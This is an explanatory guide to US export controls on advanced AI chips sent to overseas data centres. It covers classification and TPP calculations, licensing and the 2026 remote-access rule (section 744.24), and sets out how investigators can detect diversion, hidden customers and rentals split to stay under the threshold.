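# Export controls on overseas data centres and chip factories: licensing, end-use checks and the records that reveal evasion

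## What is controlled, and what counts as an export

Export controls are laws that restrict which goods, software and technical knowledge may leave a country and who may receive them. Since October 2022 the United States has applied such controls to the processors used to train and run large AI models, mainly to slow China's military modernisation and surveillance. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover items with both civilian and military uses.

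An American-made item remains subject to the Export Administration Regulations no matter how many times it is resold abroad, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance on reexports*. The regulations also cover many foreign-made items that never passed through an American factory.

Suppose a Malaysian-owned company is building a data centre in Johor, in southern Malaysia, and orders 1,000 advanced AI chips through an ordinary supply chain. A company in California designs the chips. A foundry in Taiwan (a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs) produces them, a second Taiwanese firm packages them, and a third mounts them eight to a server. A freight company carries the 125 servers through Singapore to Johor, where technicians install them in racks. US law applies at nearly every stage, even though the chips never enter the United States.

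### From the factory to the rack

The chain begins when the Californian company sends the chip design to Taiwan as files. This is an export in the everyday sense, since something leaves the United States. It also counts as one under the EAR, which cover technology and software as well as goods.

Finished chips are a harder case because they are made abroad. BIS controls them through the foreign direct product rule, which brings certain foreign-made goods under the EAR because American technology went into making them. The rule covers an advanced AI chip only if it meets two tests. The text is in BIS's *Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*.

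To meet the product test, a chip must have one of the classifications that BIS uses for advanced AI chips. It must also be either the direct product of listed US technology or software, or made in a plant with a major component that is itself such a product. A major component is any equipment essential to production, including testing machines. Advanced foundries depend on American machines and design software, so chips this powerful nearly always meet the test.

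The destination test concerns where the chip is going. In the November 2024 text, the rule covered chips bound for certain groups of countries, and chips bound for a company anywhere in the world that was headquartered, or whose ultimate parent was headquartered, in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country. (D:5 is the EAR's list of countries under a US arms embargo, and it includes China.) A Taiwanese-made chip going to a Malaysian-owned company in Johor was not covered. BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) widened the test in January 2025 to any location worldwide. BIS later dropped most of that rule but kept the worldwide scope, as the law firm Morrison Foerster points out in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

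BIS penalises foreign companies under its direct product rules. In June 2026 the German manufacturer Robert Bosch agreed to pay about $36 million for sending roughly $72 million worth of foreign-made sensors and automotive software to the Chinese company Huawei and its affiliates without a licence. According to the announcement in BIS's *News and Updates*, the sensors can be used in smartphones, wearables and cars. These are ordinary goods, so the versions of the rule aimed at particular buyers reach well beyond AI chips.

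American parts can also bring a foreign product under the EAR. Under BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, the threshold is usually controlled US content worth more than 25 per cent of the product's value, or more than 10 per cent for a few heavily sanctioned destinations. For some items, any amount of controlled US content is enough.

Under the EAR, moving the servers from Taiwan to Malaysia is a reexport, which means a shipment of a covered item from one foreign country to another. The stop in Singapore does not change this, because BIS's *Reexport*, the section of the EAR that defines the term, treats goods in transit as going to their final destination. BIS also uses the phrase "exports from abroad" when foreign-made goods leave the country of manufacture. An auditor will find both terms in company files.

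Export controls still apply after the servers reach Johor. If the operator later sells twenty of them to another company in Kuala Lumpur, the sale is an in-country transfer, meaning a change of hands within one foreign country, and it can need a licence just as a shipment across a border can. If the operator rents out time on the servers instead, no hardware moves. The AI Diffusion Rule put some limits on renting, but BIS never enforced it. Under the control in force since November 2026, whether some chip shipments need a licence depends on whom the data centre will serve.

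All this establishes only that the chips are "subject to the EAR", meaning that BIS has jurisdiction over them. Whether anyone needs a licence depends on the chip's classification, the destination, the user and the use.

### Classifying a chip

BIS sorts sensitive items by export control classification number. Advanced AI chips fall under 3A090. Computers and electronic assemblies that contain them fall under 4A090, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022). Some of these products already had a different number, typically because they encrypt data, and BIS gave those a paragraph ending in ".z". An auditor who searches the Johor paperwork only for "3A090" could therefore miss a server listed as 5A992.z, which faces the same regional controls.

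Whether a chip belongs in 3A090 depends on its total processing performance (TPP) and its performance density, which is TPP divided by the area in square millimetres of the chip's advanced logic circuitry. The thresholds below come from BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023).

| Paragraph | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
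| 3A090.b | 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 |

3A090 does not apply at all to a chip with a TPP below 4,800 if its maker neither designed nor marketed it for data centres, so most gaming hardware is exempt from the entry.

The density test is meant to catch smaller chips that a buyer could use together. A data-centre chip with a TPP of 2,000 on a 300-square-millimetre die has a density of about 6.7, which puts it in paragraph a. On a 500-square-millimetre die its density would be 4, which puts it in paragraph b. On an 800-square-millimetre die it would be 2.5, and neither paragraph would cover the chip.

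The formula for TPP is:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak number of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. Each of these operations multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third, and they make up most of the arithmetic in a neural network. The formula includes a 2 because manufacturers count each one as two operations on their datasheets. Anyone working from a datasheet can therefore multiply the published operations per second, in trillions, by the number of bits, without doubling.

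Nvidia's H100, the standard AI training chip of 2023, performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second:

990 × 16 = 15,840

The H100's total processing performance (TPP) is usually rounded to 15,800, a little over three times the 4,800 threshold. The chip runs about twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16, and multiplying its 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations per second by 8 gives the same rounded figure. If different bit lengths give different results, the highest counts. The later B200 joins two dies in one package, and BIS counts the processing units on both. Nvidia rates the B200 at about 2,250 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 36,000.

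Many chips can skip zeros in specially prepared ("sparse") data, which doubles their speed, and manufacturers often print this higher figure on datasheets. BIS counts only the ordinary "dense" figure. Using the sparse figure would give the H100 a TPP of nearly 32,000, which would not change its classification but would double the total for a whole building. Aggregate TPP is the sum of the TPP of all the chips, which is about 127,000 for one eight-chip H100 server and about 15.8 million for the 1,000 chips in Johor.

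### Licences, exceptions and listed parties

A licence is BIS's permission for a particular transaction, often with conditions. Either the country of delivery or the recipient's ownership can trigger the licence requirement for advanced AI chips. If the Johor operator's ultimate parent had been in Beijing, the seller would have needed a licence for any shipment of these chips since November 2023, wherever the data centre was.

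A licence exception lets a company proceed without applying for a licence if it meets published conditions. Licence Exception Advanced Compute Manufacturing, which matters to almost every server supply chain, allows chips to go to private firms for development, production or storage on the way to customers outside Macau and the D:5 countries. Under the January 2025 BIS text, the parties must be able to account for the number of chips entering and leaving each facility, with records updated at least every six months. A firm that a foreign government owns or controls does not qualify, so a state-owned assembler or warehouse in a publicly funded project would need some other authorisation.

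BIS also restricts exports to named parties. A company on the Entity List usually cannot receive any item subject to the EAR without a licence, including ordinary commercial goods that are not on the control list. In September 2025 BIS extended this restriction to companies at least 50 per cent owned by listed ones. It then suspended the extension from 10 November 2025 until 9 November 2026, under a notice in the Federal Register (2025). Whether a shipment to a listed company's subsidiary needs a licence can therefore depend on the shipment date.

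When an application arrives, the officials reviewing it have a policy telling them where to begin:

- Under a presumption of approval, the licence issues unless the reviewers find a reason to refuse.
- Under a presumption of denial, refusal is the default and the applicant has to overcome it.
- Case-by-case review has no default, and the facts of the transaction decide.

Under the 2023 rule, BIS applied a presumption of denial to shipments to Macau and the D:5 countries, and a presumption of approval to shipments to most other controlled destinations. Companies based in Macau or a D:5 country did not qualify for the presumption of approval. BIS reviewed certain less sensitive items case by case.

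BIS can change how it reviews licence applications without changing which exports need a licence. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026) moved Nvidia's H200 and similar chips for China from presumed denial to case-by-case review. The H200 has more memory than the H100 but about the same TPP. Applicants must show that the sale will not reduce the chip production capacity available to US customers, that the Chinese buyer screens its own customers, and that an independent US laboratory has tested the product. Finding an H200 in China no longer proves a violation, so an investigator has to ask for the licence.

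### The knowledge test

Several of these requirements, including the destination test for foreign-made chips and the 2026 rule on data centres, depend on what a party knew. The EAR define "knowledge" more broadly than everyday speech does, covering both certainty and "an awareness of a high probability" that a fact exists or will come about (quoted in Bureau of Industry and Security, 2004). BIS can infer that awareness from evidence that a person consciously disregarded facts or wilfully avoided learning them.

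In its "know your customer" guidance, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tells exporters to look for red flags, which are abnormal circumstances that point to an inappropriate use, user or destination. Suppose the server maker's engineers visit Johor and find that the building has electricity for only a tenth of the order. That is a red flag, and if the sales team ships everything without asking where the rest will run, it cannot safely claim ignorance later.

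An investigator therefore has to establish where the chips went and what each company knew when it shipped them. Shipping records and inspections may show the destination, while evidence of what a company knew comes from emails, site-visit notes and customer questionnaires. If a restricted buyer ends up with the chips but an honest seller had no reason to suspect it, the party to pursue is further down the supply chain.

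### Three routes of bypass

Bypass here means getting round the controls through a project in a third country. There are three ways to do it.

In diversion, a controlled item physically goes to a place, user or use that its licence or the rules do not allow. Someone might fly thirty of the Johor servers on to China, or move them across town to a company whose parent is in China. Either way, the racks would hold fewer servers than the invoices list, and an on-site count would reveal the shortfall.

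Unlicensed remote access occurs when a company based in a D:5 country or Macau uses the chips over a network and nobody obtained the licence needed to supply the chips or the service. Renting to such a company is not in itself a violation, because the November 2026 rule applies above 12,000,000 aggregate TPP and BIS can license the arrangement. The servers stay where they should be, so inspectors visiting Johor would find nothing wrong, and the evidence has to come from contracts, payments and usage logs.

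Manufacture for a concealed customer happens earlier, at the foundry, when a design company with an acceptable address orders chips that are really for a restricted company. The finished chips may never pass through a monitored data centre. In its *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), BIS gave much of the responsibility for detecting this to foundries and to outsourced assembly and test companies (OSATs), which package finished chips. Separate controls cover the equipment that a chip factory needs.

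### How the rules changed, 2022 to 2026

BIS has rewritten these controls often enough that the date of a shipment is one of the first facts to pin down.

BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), released on 7 October 2022, introduced the first controls on advanced computing chips and the computers containing them. The controls targeted China. In October 2023, BIS rebuilt the chip classification around total processing performance and performance density, and extended the licence requirement to several dozen more countries. It also added a headquarters test, so that a Chinese company could no longer avoid the requirement by taking delivery through an overseas subsidiary. Most of these changes took effect on 17 November 2023.

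The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, in its last days. The rule would have required licences for advanced AI chips worldwide, with countries sorted into tiers, and it created a control on the weights (learned parameters) of some AI models. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to start complying with most of it. On 13 May the Trump administration's BIS announced it would not enforce the rule and would replace it, according to Morrison Foerster's update to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025).

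As a result, for eighteen months the printed regulations contained requirements that BIS had said it would not enforce. The AI Diffusion Rule had also moved the 2023 headquarters test for the most powerful chips into its own worldwide licence requirement, so some exporters wondered whether that test had lapsed too. On 31 May 2026, BIS stated in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* that the test had applied throughout.

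Formal rescission came on 19 November 2026, with BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). (Following an executive order, the rule uses "super intelligence" where earlier texts used "artificial intelligence".) The rule also introduced the control on data centres that serve companies from D:5 countries or Macau, and added a licence requirement for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. Companies with a US headquarters or a US ultimate parent are exempt from this last requirement if the supplier reports the shipments.

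In March 2026, BIS was not enforcing any licence requirement on a delivery of H100s to the Malaysian-owned operator in Johor, so long as the chips were not for a company based in a D:5 country or Macau. The same delivery in December 2026 needs a licence.

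## Deciding whether a foreign data centre needs a licence

BIS licenses exports, reexports and in-country transfers, not data centres themselves, so a compliance officer has to ask whether a particular delivery of chips, or a later change in how someone uses them, needs a licence. The answer depends on where the chips are going, where the recipient's ultimate parent has its headquarters, and which customers the data centre will serve. Any one of these can create a licence requirement, so the officer has to check all three.

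### The country

According to Morrison Foerster, the November 2026 rule restored earlier licence requirements for three of the EAR's country groups: D:1 (national security concerns), D:4 (missile technology concerns) and D:5 (arms embargoes). D:4 has long included Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. BIS then added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The Secretary of Commerce can name further countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser, so the officer should check the list before each shipment.

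The exemption for American companies in the five added countries depends on who receives the chips. A Taiwanese server maker can deliver to an American cloud company's subsidiary in Johor without a licence under this heading, provided it reports the shipment, but an American seller cannot use the exemption if its buyer is Malaysian-owned. In a government-funded project, the contract may name an American firm as builder while a state-owned company takes delivery. The officer must then establish who will receive and use the chips, because having an American builder does not by itself qualify the shipment for the exemption.

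BIS also let some shipments already in transit on 19 November finish their journey under the old rules. That allowance lasts until 21 December 2026, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis: US rule on Nov 19 closes remote-access loophole* (2026), which summarises an analysis by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis.

For most of Europe, or for Japan, there is usually no licence requirement based on the country alone.

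### The recipient's parent

A shipment also needs a licence, wherever the data centre is, if the company receiving the chips or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or a D:5 country. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* listed 22 countries in D:5 as of January 2025, including China, Russia, Iran, Iraq, Lebanon and Venezuela.

BIS restated this test in its guidance of May 2026. Some companies had presumably shipped chips to Chinese-owned data centres while the test's status was in doubt. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* describes a temporary reprieve under which genuine data centre operators already using such chips, and otherwise following the EAR, could go on using, storing, servicing and disposing of them until further notice. The reprieve does not cover new deliveries. BIS also pointed companies to its procedure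 for voluntary self-disclosure, in which a company reports its own possible violations. Greenberg Traurig took this as a hint that BIS expected exporters to review past sales.

An auditor who finds a Chinese-owned data centre running H100s in Malaysia should therefore check separately whether the company that sold the servers needed a licence, because it may have needed one even if the operator was free to keep them running.

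The parent test has a gap because it covers only the company that receives the chips, not the companies that rent them. A Malaysian-owned operator could receive 1,000 chips and rent them all to a company in Beijing, an arrangement that could pass until November 2026.

### The customers: section 744.24

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed much of the gap with a new section of the EAR, 744.24. BIS explains that a supplier needs a licence if it has "knowledge" that the data centre receiving the chips will supply a significant amount of computing power to customers based in Macau or a D:5 country. The access can be "direct or indirect" and "to or for" the customer. As in the parent test, a customer counts as based in one of these places if either it or its ultimate parent is headquartered there. Anyone with a borderline case should work from the text of the rule that created the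 section (91 FR 74970).

The customer's location is what matters here, so the section applies to data centres in Norway or Canada as much as to those in Malaysia. The news summary accompanying Johnson (2026), *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, did not make this clear, describing restrictions on sales to data centres "in arms-embargoed nations". The section also applies to American operators abroad. The exemption described above lifts only the requirement for the five added countries, so an American cloud company in Johor still needs to know who its tenants are. Data centres inside the United States appear to fall outside the section, since delivering chips to them involves no export, reexport or transfer within a foreign country.

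"Direct or indirect" matters because many customers rent through intermediaries. If a Singaporean reseller rents 1,000 chips from the operator and sublets them to a Chinese AI company, the operator is providing indirect access. "To or for" covers a contractor that trains a model on a Chinese company's behalf.

Whether a shipment needs a licence depends on the service that the data centre provides, not on the size of the shipment. Suppose an operator already rents 2,000 H100s to a Chinese company and orders eight more for a local university. Read literally, the rule requires a licence for the eight, because they are going to a data centre that provides significant compute to a Chinese company.

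The controlled items are the chips and servers described in the previous section, including those whose classification ends in ".z", along with related software and technology. Morrison Foerster notes that the list omits high-bandwidth memory sold separately, which has its own paragraph, 3A090.c.

#### How much is significant

Compute is significant above 12,000,000 aggregate TPP. To turn that into chips, divide by the TPP of one chip:

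12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 759.5

At 15,800 TPP each, 759 H100s fall just under the threshold and 760 just over it. The AI Diffusion Rule would have set a quota of 790,000,000 TPP for many countries. Perkins Coie equated that quota with about 50,000 high-end chips, which also works out to 15,800 TPP each.

Newer hardware reaches the threshold with far fewer chips. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 is a single rack of 72 chips. Each chip performs about 2,500 trillion dense 16-bit operations per second, slightly more than the B200 sold for ordinary servers. That makes 40,000 TPP per chip and 2,880,000 per rack.

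| Hardware | TPP per unit | Most units without exceeding 12,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| H100 chip | 15,800 | 759 |
| Server with eight H100s | 126,400 | 94 |
| B200 chip | 36,000 | 333 |
| GB200 NVL72 rack | 2,880,000 | 4 |

TPP measures speed, so the threshold does not depend on how long a customer uses the chips. On a straightforward reading, a customer that uses 700 H100s all year stays under it, while one that uses 2,000 for a weekend goes over. When tenants share a pool of machines, a cautious operator would count the most chips the customer can use at once. It should take this number from the contract and the system settings, because average use will understate it.

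It is also not entirely clear whose compute to add together. BIS refers to access by "an entity" in one passage and by "companies" in another. Suppose two unrelated Chinese firms each rent 400 H100s in the same building. Each has 6,320,000 TPP, and together they have 12,640,000. A cautious supplier would add them up. Morrison Foerster lists the threshold and how to add up compute as matters for companies to raise with BIS, which is taking comments until 19 January 2027.

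#### Linked data centres

An operator cannot stay under the threshold by splitting its chips between two buildings and running them as one, because BIS counts "linked data centres" together. These are sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. A network connection between two sites cannot be enough to link them, since every large data centre is connected to the internet. The officer needs to find out whether the same software assigns jobs at both sites, whether customers' files are copied between them, and whether a customer sees one pool of machines or two.

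Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the computers that serve Chinese customers from the rest. An auditor should check that the separation exists in the network, because separate names in a sales brochure don't prove that the computers are separated.

#### No allowance for small amounts of American content

The de minimis rule usually exempts foreign products with little American content. A company cannot use this exemption when it knows that the product will end up providing compute above the threshold to a company based in a D:5 country or Macau. In that case, if a manufacturer in Japan builds American-made AI chips into a large computer, the chips still count even if they account for only a fifth of its price. Morrison Foerster calls this a "see-through" provision, since BIS in effect looks through the finished machine to the chips inside.

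#### Changes after delivery

The EAR treat a change of use within a foreign country as an in-country transfer, even if nobody moves the equipment. Section 744.24 relies on this definition, so if a data centre begins providing significant compute to a Chinese company a year after the chips arrived, whoever makes the transfer, such as the owner or operator, needs a licence at that point. This applies even if the original export was lawful and that party had no role in it.

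The supplier's duty, by contrast, depends on what it knew when it shipped, but it still has to enquire. BIS expects chip exporters and data centres to carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, including any direct or indirect ownership from Macau or a D:5 country. Nvidia has already warned customers that serving Chinese clients could expose them to lawsuits (Morales, 2026, *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule*). After such a warning, an operator will struggle to argue that it had no reason to ask who its tenants were.

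#### Recommender systems

The licence requirement does not apply to commercial recommender systems, such as software that chooses which products an online shop displays or which videos a social media user sees next. BIS's reason is that these systems do not pose the same threat to national security.

The exception applies to how the chips are used, so a Chinese social media company is not exempt just because it has a recommender. The same chips can rank videos and train a language model on the same day, so an operator relying on the exception needs some continuing evidence of what the tenant runs. A sentence in the contract is weak evidence. Moving exempt chips to model training would be a change of use of the kind just described.

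#### Review and the grace period

BIS will decide applications under section 744.24 case by case. This is more lenient than the presumption of denial that BIS applied in 2023 to shipments of the same chips to China.

Operators that were already providing significant compute to these customers before the rule was published have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. As BIS has worded the requirement, a pending application is not enough. An operator that misses the date will "face future export restrictions". BIS does not specify these in its summary, but an obvious possibility is that the operator could no longer buy American chips.

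### Three invented cases

**A small tenant in a large building.** A Polish-owned data centre near Warsaw has 4,000 H100s and orders 500 more. One tenant, the European subsidiary of a Chinese carmaker, rents 200. Poland is not on any of the lists, and the recipient's parent is Polish. The tenant counts as a Chinese company because of its parent, so the officer calculates its share: 200 × 15,800 = 3,160,000 TPP, about a quarter of the threshold. The order needs no licence under section 744.24, and the building's total of 63 million TPP does not affect this. The officer should record the calculation and set an alert for when the tenant asks for more chips, since another 560 would take it over the threshold.

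Suppose a Norwegian operator rents 400 H100s near Oslo and 400 near Stockholm to the same Beijing software company. Each site provides 6,320,000 TPP, which is under the threshold, but if the sites are linked, the total is 12,640,000 TPP and the operator needs a licence. The sites are linked if the network diagram shows a private fibre connection and the job scheduler sends the customer's work to whichever site is free, copying the data as it goes. If the customer instead used separate accounts at each site, with no shared scheduling or storage, the operator would have a good argument that the sites were not linked.

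The operator could also cross the threshold without any new chips or customers. If the two sites were separate in January and the operator's engineers joined them in June, it would have crossed in June. An officer who checks only purchase orders would not notice, so the engineers need to know to call the compliance department about such a project.

**A tenant bought by a Chinese company.** The operator in Johor receives its 1,000 H100s in January 2027 under a BIS licence, which it needs because the chips are going to Malaysia. It rents 900 of them to a Singaporean robotics company. In June a company in Shenzhen buys the robotics company. The same engineers keep using the same servers under the same contract, but their employer's ultimate parent is now in China. The rented chips have a combined processing performance of 900 × 15,800 = 14,220,000, and the operator needs a licence under section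 744.24 to continue the service. The 90-day grace period does not apply, because the operator was not yet serving a Chinese company in November 2026.

The operator could suspend the tenant while it applies, or cut the tenant to 750 chips (11,850,000 TPP). Either is disruptive, and the original licence may carry its own conditions. The operator would do better to require tenants to give notice of any planned change of ownership, so that it learns of a sale before it closes. The position of the server maker that supplied the chips depends on whether it knew in January that the sale was likely. A December press report in its files announcing the talks would be evidence that it did.

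### Is 12,000,000 the right number?

One complaint is that the threshold is too low. It amounts to roughly one megawatt of H100 servers, while operators now plan data centres in the hundreds of megawatts. It is about one sixty-sixth of the quota the AI Diffusion Rule would have given a single country. As chips get faster, fewer of them will be needed to reach the threshold, which equals 759 H100s but only 300 of the chips in a GB200 rack. A Chinese bank or carmaker with an ordinary commercial need could soon exceed it. According to AIAIAI.FYI, SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule came out.

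That last figure shows that the rule is expensive, but not that the threshold is wrong, since one several times higher would still have caught the largest contracts. It is also reasonable to lower the threshold as chips improve, because fewer chips can then supply the computing power needed to train the same model. Defenders also reply that a company over the threshold can apply for a licence and get a case-by-case review. But a customer that needs computers next month may not wait for BIS, and an operator cannot easily borrow against a contract that depends on an unpredictable decision.

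Others could argue, conversely, that 759 H100s is a lot to allow without a licence. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model in 2024 took about 2.8 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H800, which calculates as fast as the H100. On 759 chips, that would take about five months. V3 was among the best openly available models of its day, so the threshold slows serious work but does not prevent it. Companies now train their leading models with far more computing power than V3 needed. BIS's stated aim is to stop both the training and running of advanced models, but a limit of this size is better suited to restricting training, because running a finished model takes many fewer chips at a time.

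The most serious objection for an investigator is that customers can split their use between operators. The threshold applies to each data centre or linked group, so a company could rent 700 chips from each of five unconnected operators and stay under it at every one, and no single operator would see the total of 3,500.

Training a large model works badly across separate sites, because the chips must exchange huge amounts of data many times a minute. If the customer solved this by joining the sites into one system, the sites would start to look like linked data centres. It is less clear how BIS would treat a link that the customer made without the operators' knowledge. Using a finished model to answer users' questions avoids the problem, because each site can do that alone. SemiAnalysis expects Chinese companies to move towards training their models at home and running them abroad.

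Scale also limits what a customer can gain by splitting a large rental into smaller ones. SemiAnalysis also estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China. Matching that through rentals of about a megawatt each would take well over a thousand separate arrangements. Splitting rentals is therefore a weakness in the controls for modest uses, but a poor way to assemble a very large training cluster. An investigator who finds several rentals by the same customer just below 12,000,000 TPP has good reason to ask what connects them.

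### Cloud access before November 2026

For most of the history of cloud computing, BIS did not treat renting a computer as exporting it. In January 2009 it concluded in an advisory opinion, a written answer to a company's question about the rules, that providing computing capacity through a grid or cloud was not subject to the EAR, and it reaffirmed this in 2014. The law firm Wiley recounts this history in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) and adds that BIS took a similar view of software. A foreign customer could use a program on an American server without an export taking place, so long as the customer could not download the program and received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

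The reasoning is that export controls were written for things that move. When a company in Shanghai rents a server in Johor, the chip stays in Johor, and only the company's data and results move.

By the 2020s that position suited Chinese AI companies very well. The AI Diffusion Rule was partly an attempt to limit their use of offshore data centres, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update*. In January 2026 BIS tried a narrower approach and began to review licences for H200s going to China case by case. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) explains that the required customer screening was meant partly to stop unauthorised parties, especially listed companies and those tied to foreign militaries, from accessing the chips remotely. That protection existed only where BIS had granted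 a licence and could attach conditions.

BIS still licenses moving the chips or changing their use, and now considers whom they will serve. Section 744.24 does not declare cloud computing an export, though some reports have said it does. Wiley reads the new rule as one that "materially narrows" the old position without entirely overturning it. Below the threshold, the 2009 and 2014 opinions therefore still seem to have some use for an operator, although a listed customer or a military use can raise separate problems.

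#### What about earlier deployments?

It is less clear whether operators that served large Chinese customers before November 2026 broke the law. Morrison Foerster says BIS made "significant but contestable" assertions in the new rule about the legal status of those deployments. In the introduction to the rule, BIS calls section 744.24 a "logical extension of existing controls" and states that a licence was already required to export advanced chips "for" companies headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country.

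The word "for" can be interpreted narrowly or broadly. The narrow reading is that the Chinese company was to receive the chips. The broad reading also covers chips that a Malaysian operator bought in 2025 to fill a Chinese tenant's order, even though the tenant never handled them.

Operators have good arguments for the narrow reading. BIS had said twice that providing computing capacity was outside the EAR, and Wiley concludes that US export controls did not bar data centres from offering such access before the new rule. The new section, with its own threshold and 90-day grace period, also seems unnecessary if a licence was already required. Even supporters of the rule describe the earlier situation as a gap. In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), its chair, John Moolenaar, praised the rule for closing "loopholes". That word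 normally implies that the conduct was lawful, although a politician's press release carries no legal weight.

The advisory opinions concerned the service and gave no assurance that a supplier could ship chips to an intermediary that was really buying for a Chinese company. If the tenant chose the hardware, paid for it in advance and had the right to take it away when the contract ended, the operator starts to look like a company that was only storing the tenant's chips. An auditor reviewing an older deployment should therefore find out who ordered and paid for the chips, who could physically remove them, and whether the tenant's contract came before the purchase. The company's lawyers can then use those facts to judge whether a voluntary disclosure is wise.

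Companies may find it harder than usual to get authoritative answers about what the new text means, because the officials who normally explain a rule to exporters are usually the ones who drafted it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan, in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026), "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS."

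#### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress has been considering a more direct solution. The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS control remote access by amending the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the law that gives BIS its powers. The House of Representatives passed one version in September 2024, but the Senate did not take it up. The House passed another by a large majority in January 2026 and sent it to the Senate. If that version does not become law before the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

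Under section 744.24, BIS needs a shipment, a reexport or a change of use abroad before it can require a licence. The new power would let it write rules for the rental itself, regardless of who owned the chips or when they arrived. Those rules could also cover computers inside the United States, which a Chinese company can rent without any chip crossing a border.

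## Finding out who is behind the buyer and the users

A seller cannot tell whether a delivery needs a licence until it knows who will receive the chips, who will use them and who owns those companies. Exporters find this out through a "know your customer" check, a term banks also use. A server maker checks its buyers before shipping, and a data centre operator needs to check its tenants in the same way.

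### The check, step by step

The purchase order for the 125 servers in Johor may name only one company, but a deal like this usually has several parties. The buyer orders the servers, the consignee takes delivery, the operator runs the data centre, and the tenants use the chips. The first three are the same company in a simple project, but in a government-funded one they may be a state development agency, a building contractor and a cloud firm.

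The officer starts by writing down the name and role of each party, and of anyone else who pays the invoices. In the 2025 case against ALX Solutions, a Californian company accused of sending AI chips to China, payments allegedly came from companies that the paperwork did not list as recipients. Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* describes this and several similar cases.

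BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) suggests asking a customer for its address, website and line of business, the address where the chips will be installed, and the headquarters locations of its ultimate parent and the end user's ultimate parent. The customer should also say whether it will use the chips itself, keep them in stock, resell them to a named buyer or rent them out. A new customer should supply its business licence.

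Next, the officer traces each party to its ultimate parent. They get the company's entry from the official registry, look up every shareholder that is itself a company, and continue until the chain ends in a person, a government or a company with no parent. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) proposes that exporters collect the percentage each shareholder owns and the names of directors, top executives and beneficial owners (the people who ultimately own the company). An ownership chart from the customer is useful, but the officer should check it against the registries.

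The officer then searches for all these names, including the parents and directors, on the US government's restricted-party lists. Besides the Entity List, the main ones are:

- the Denied Persons List, of people and companies that BIS has barred from exporting or receiving US goods
- the Unverified List, of companies whose legitimacy BIS could not confirm
- the Military End-User List
- the Treasury Department's sanctions lists.

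A Chinese company's name can have several English spellings, so it helps to search for the Chinese characters too. A new company's absence from restricted-party lists is weak evidence that it is legitimate, because regulators have had little time to add it.

Finally, the officer compares the declared use with the company's actual business, using annual reports, staff numbers and earlier contracts. A firm with sales of $2 million a year that orders $30 million of servers may have a good explanation, such as a loan from a development bank, but the officer needs to see the loan agreement.

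Tenants need the same checks, and the list of countries to ask about depends on the rule. Under the January 2026 policy on selling H200s to China (Federal Register, 2026), a licence applicant must name remote users who are located in, or have an ultimate parent in, any of eight places, including China, Russia and Iran. The D:5 list is much longer and includes Lebanon, so an operator whose customer form covers only those eight places would miss a tenant with a Lebanese parent.

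### Headquarters, incorporation, ownership and control

People often say that a company "is Chinese" without saying in what sense. An officer has to separate four facts.

| Fact | Meaning | Where to look | Role in the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incorporation | Which country's law created the company | Company registry | Does not settle the parent test |
| Headquarters | Where senior managers run the company | Office leases, payroll, board minutes | Can trigger a licence requirement |
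| Ownership | Who holds the shares, directly or through other companies | Share registers, annual reports | Leads to the ultimate parent |
| Control | Who can make the main decisions | Shareholder agreements, loan terms | Part of the checks BIS expects |

The licence tests depend on headquarters, but the Bureau of Industry and Security expects due diligence to cover ownership and control as well. A 20 per cent Chinese shareholding does not by itself make an operator Chinese, but the seller should know about it.

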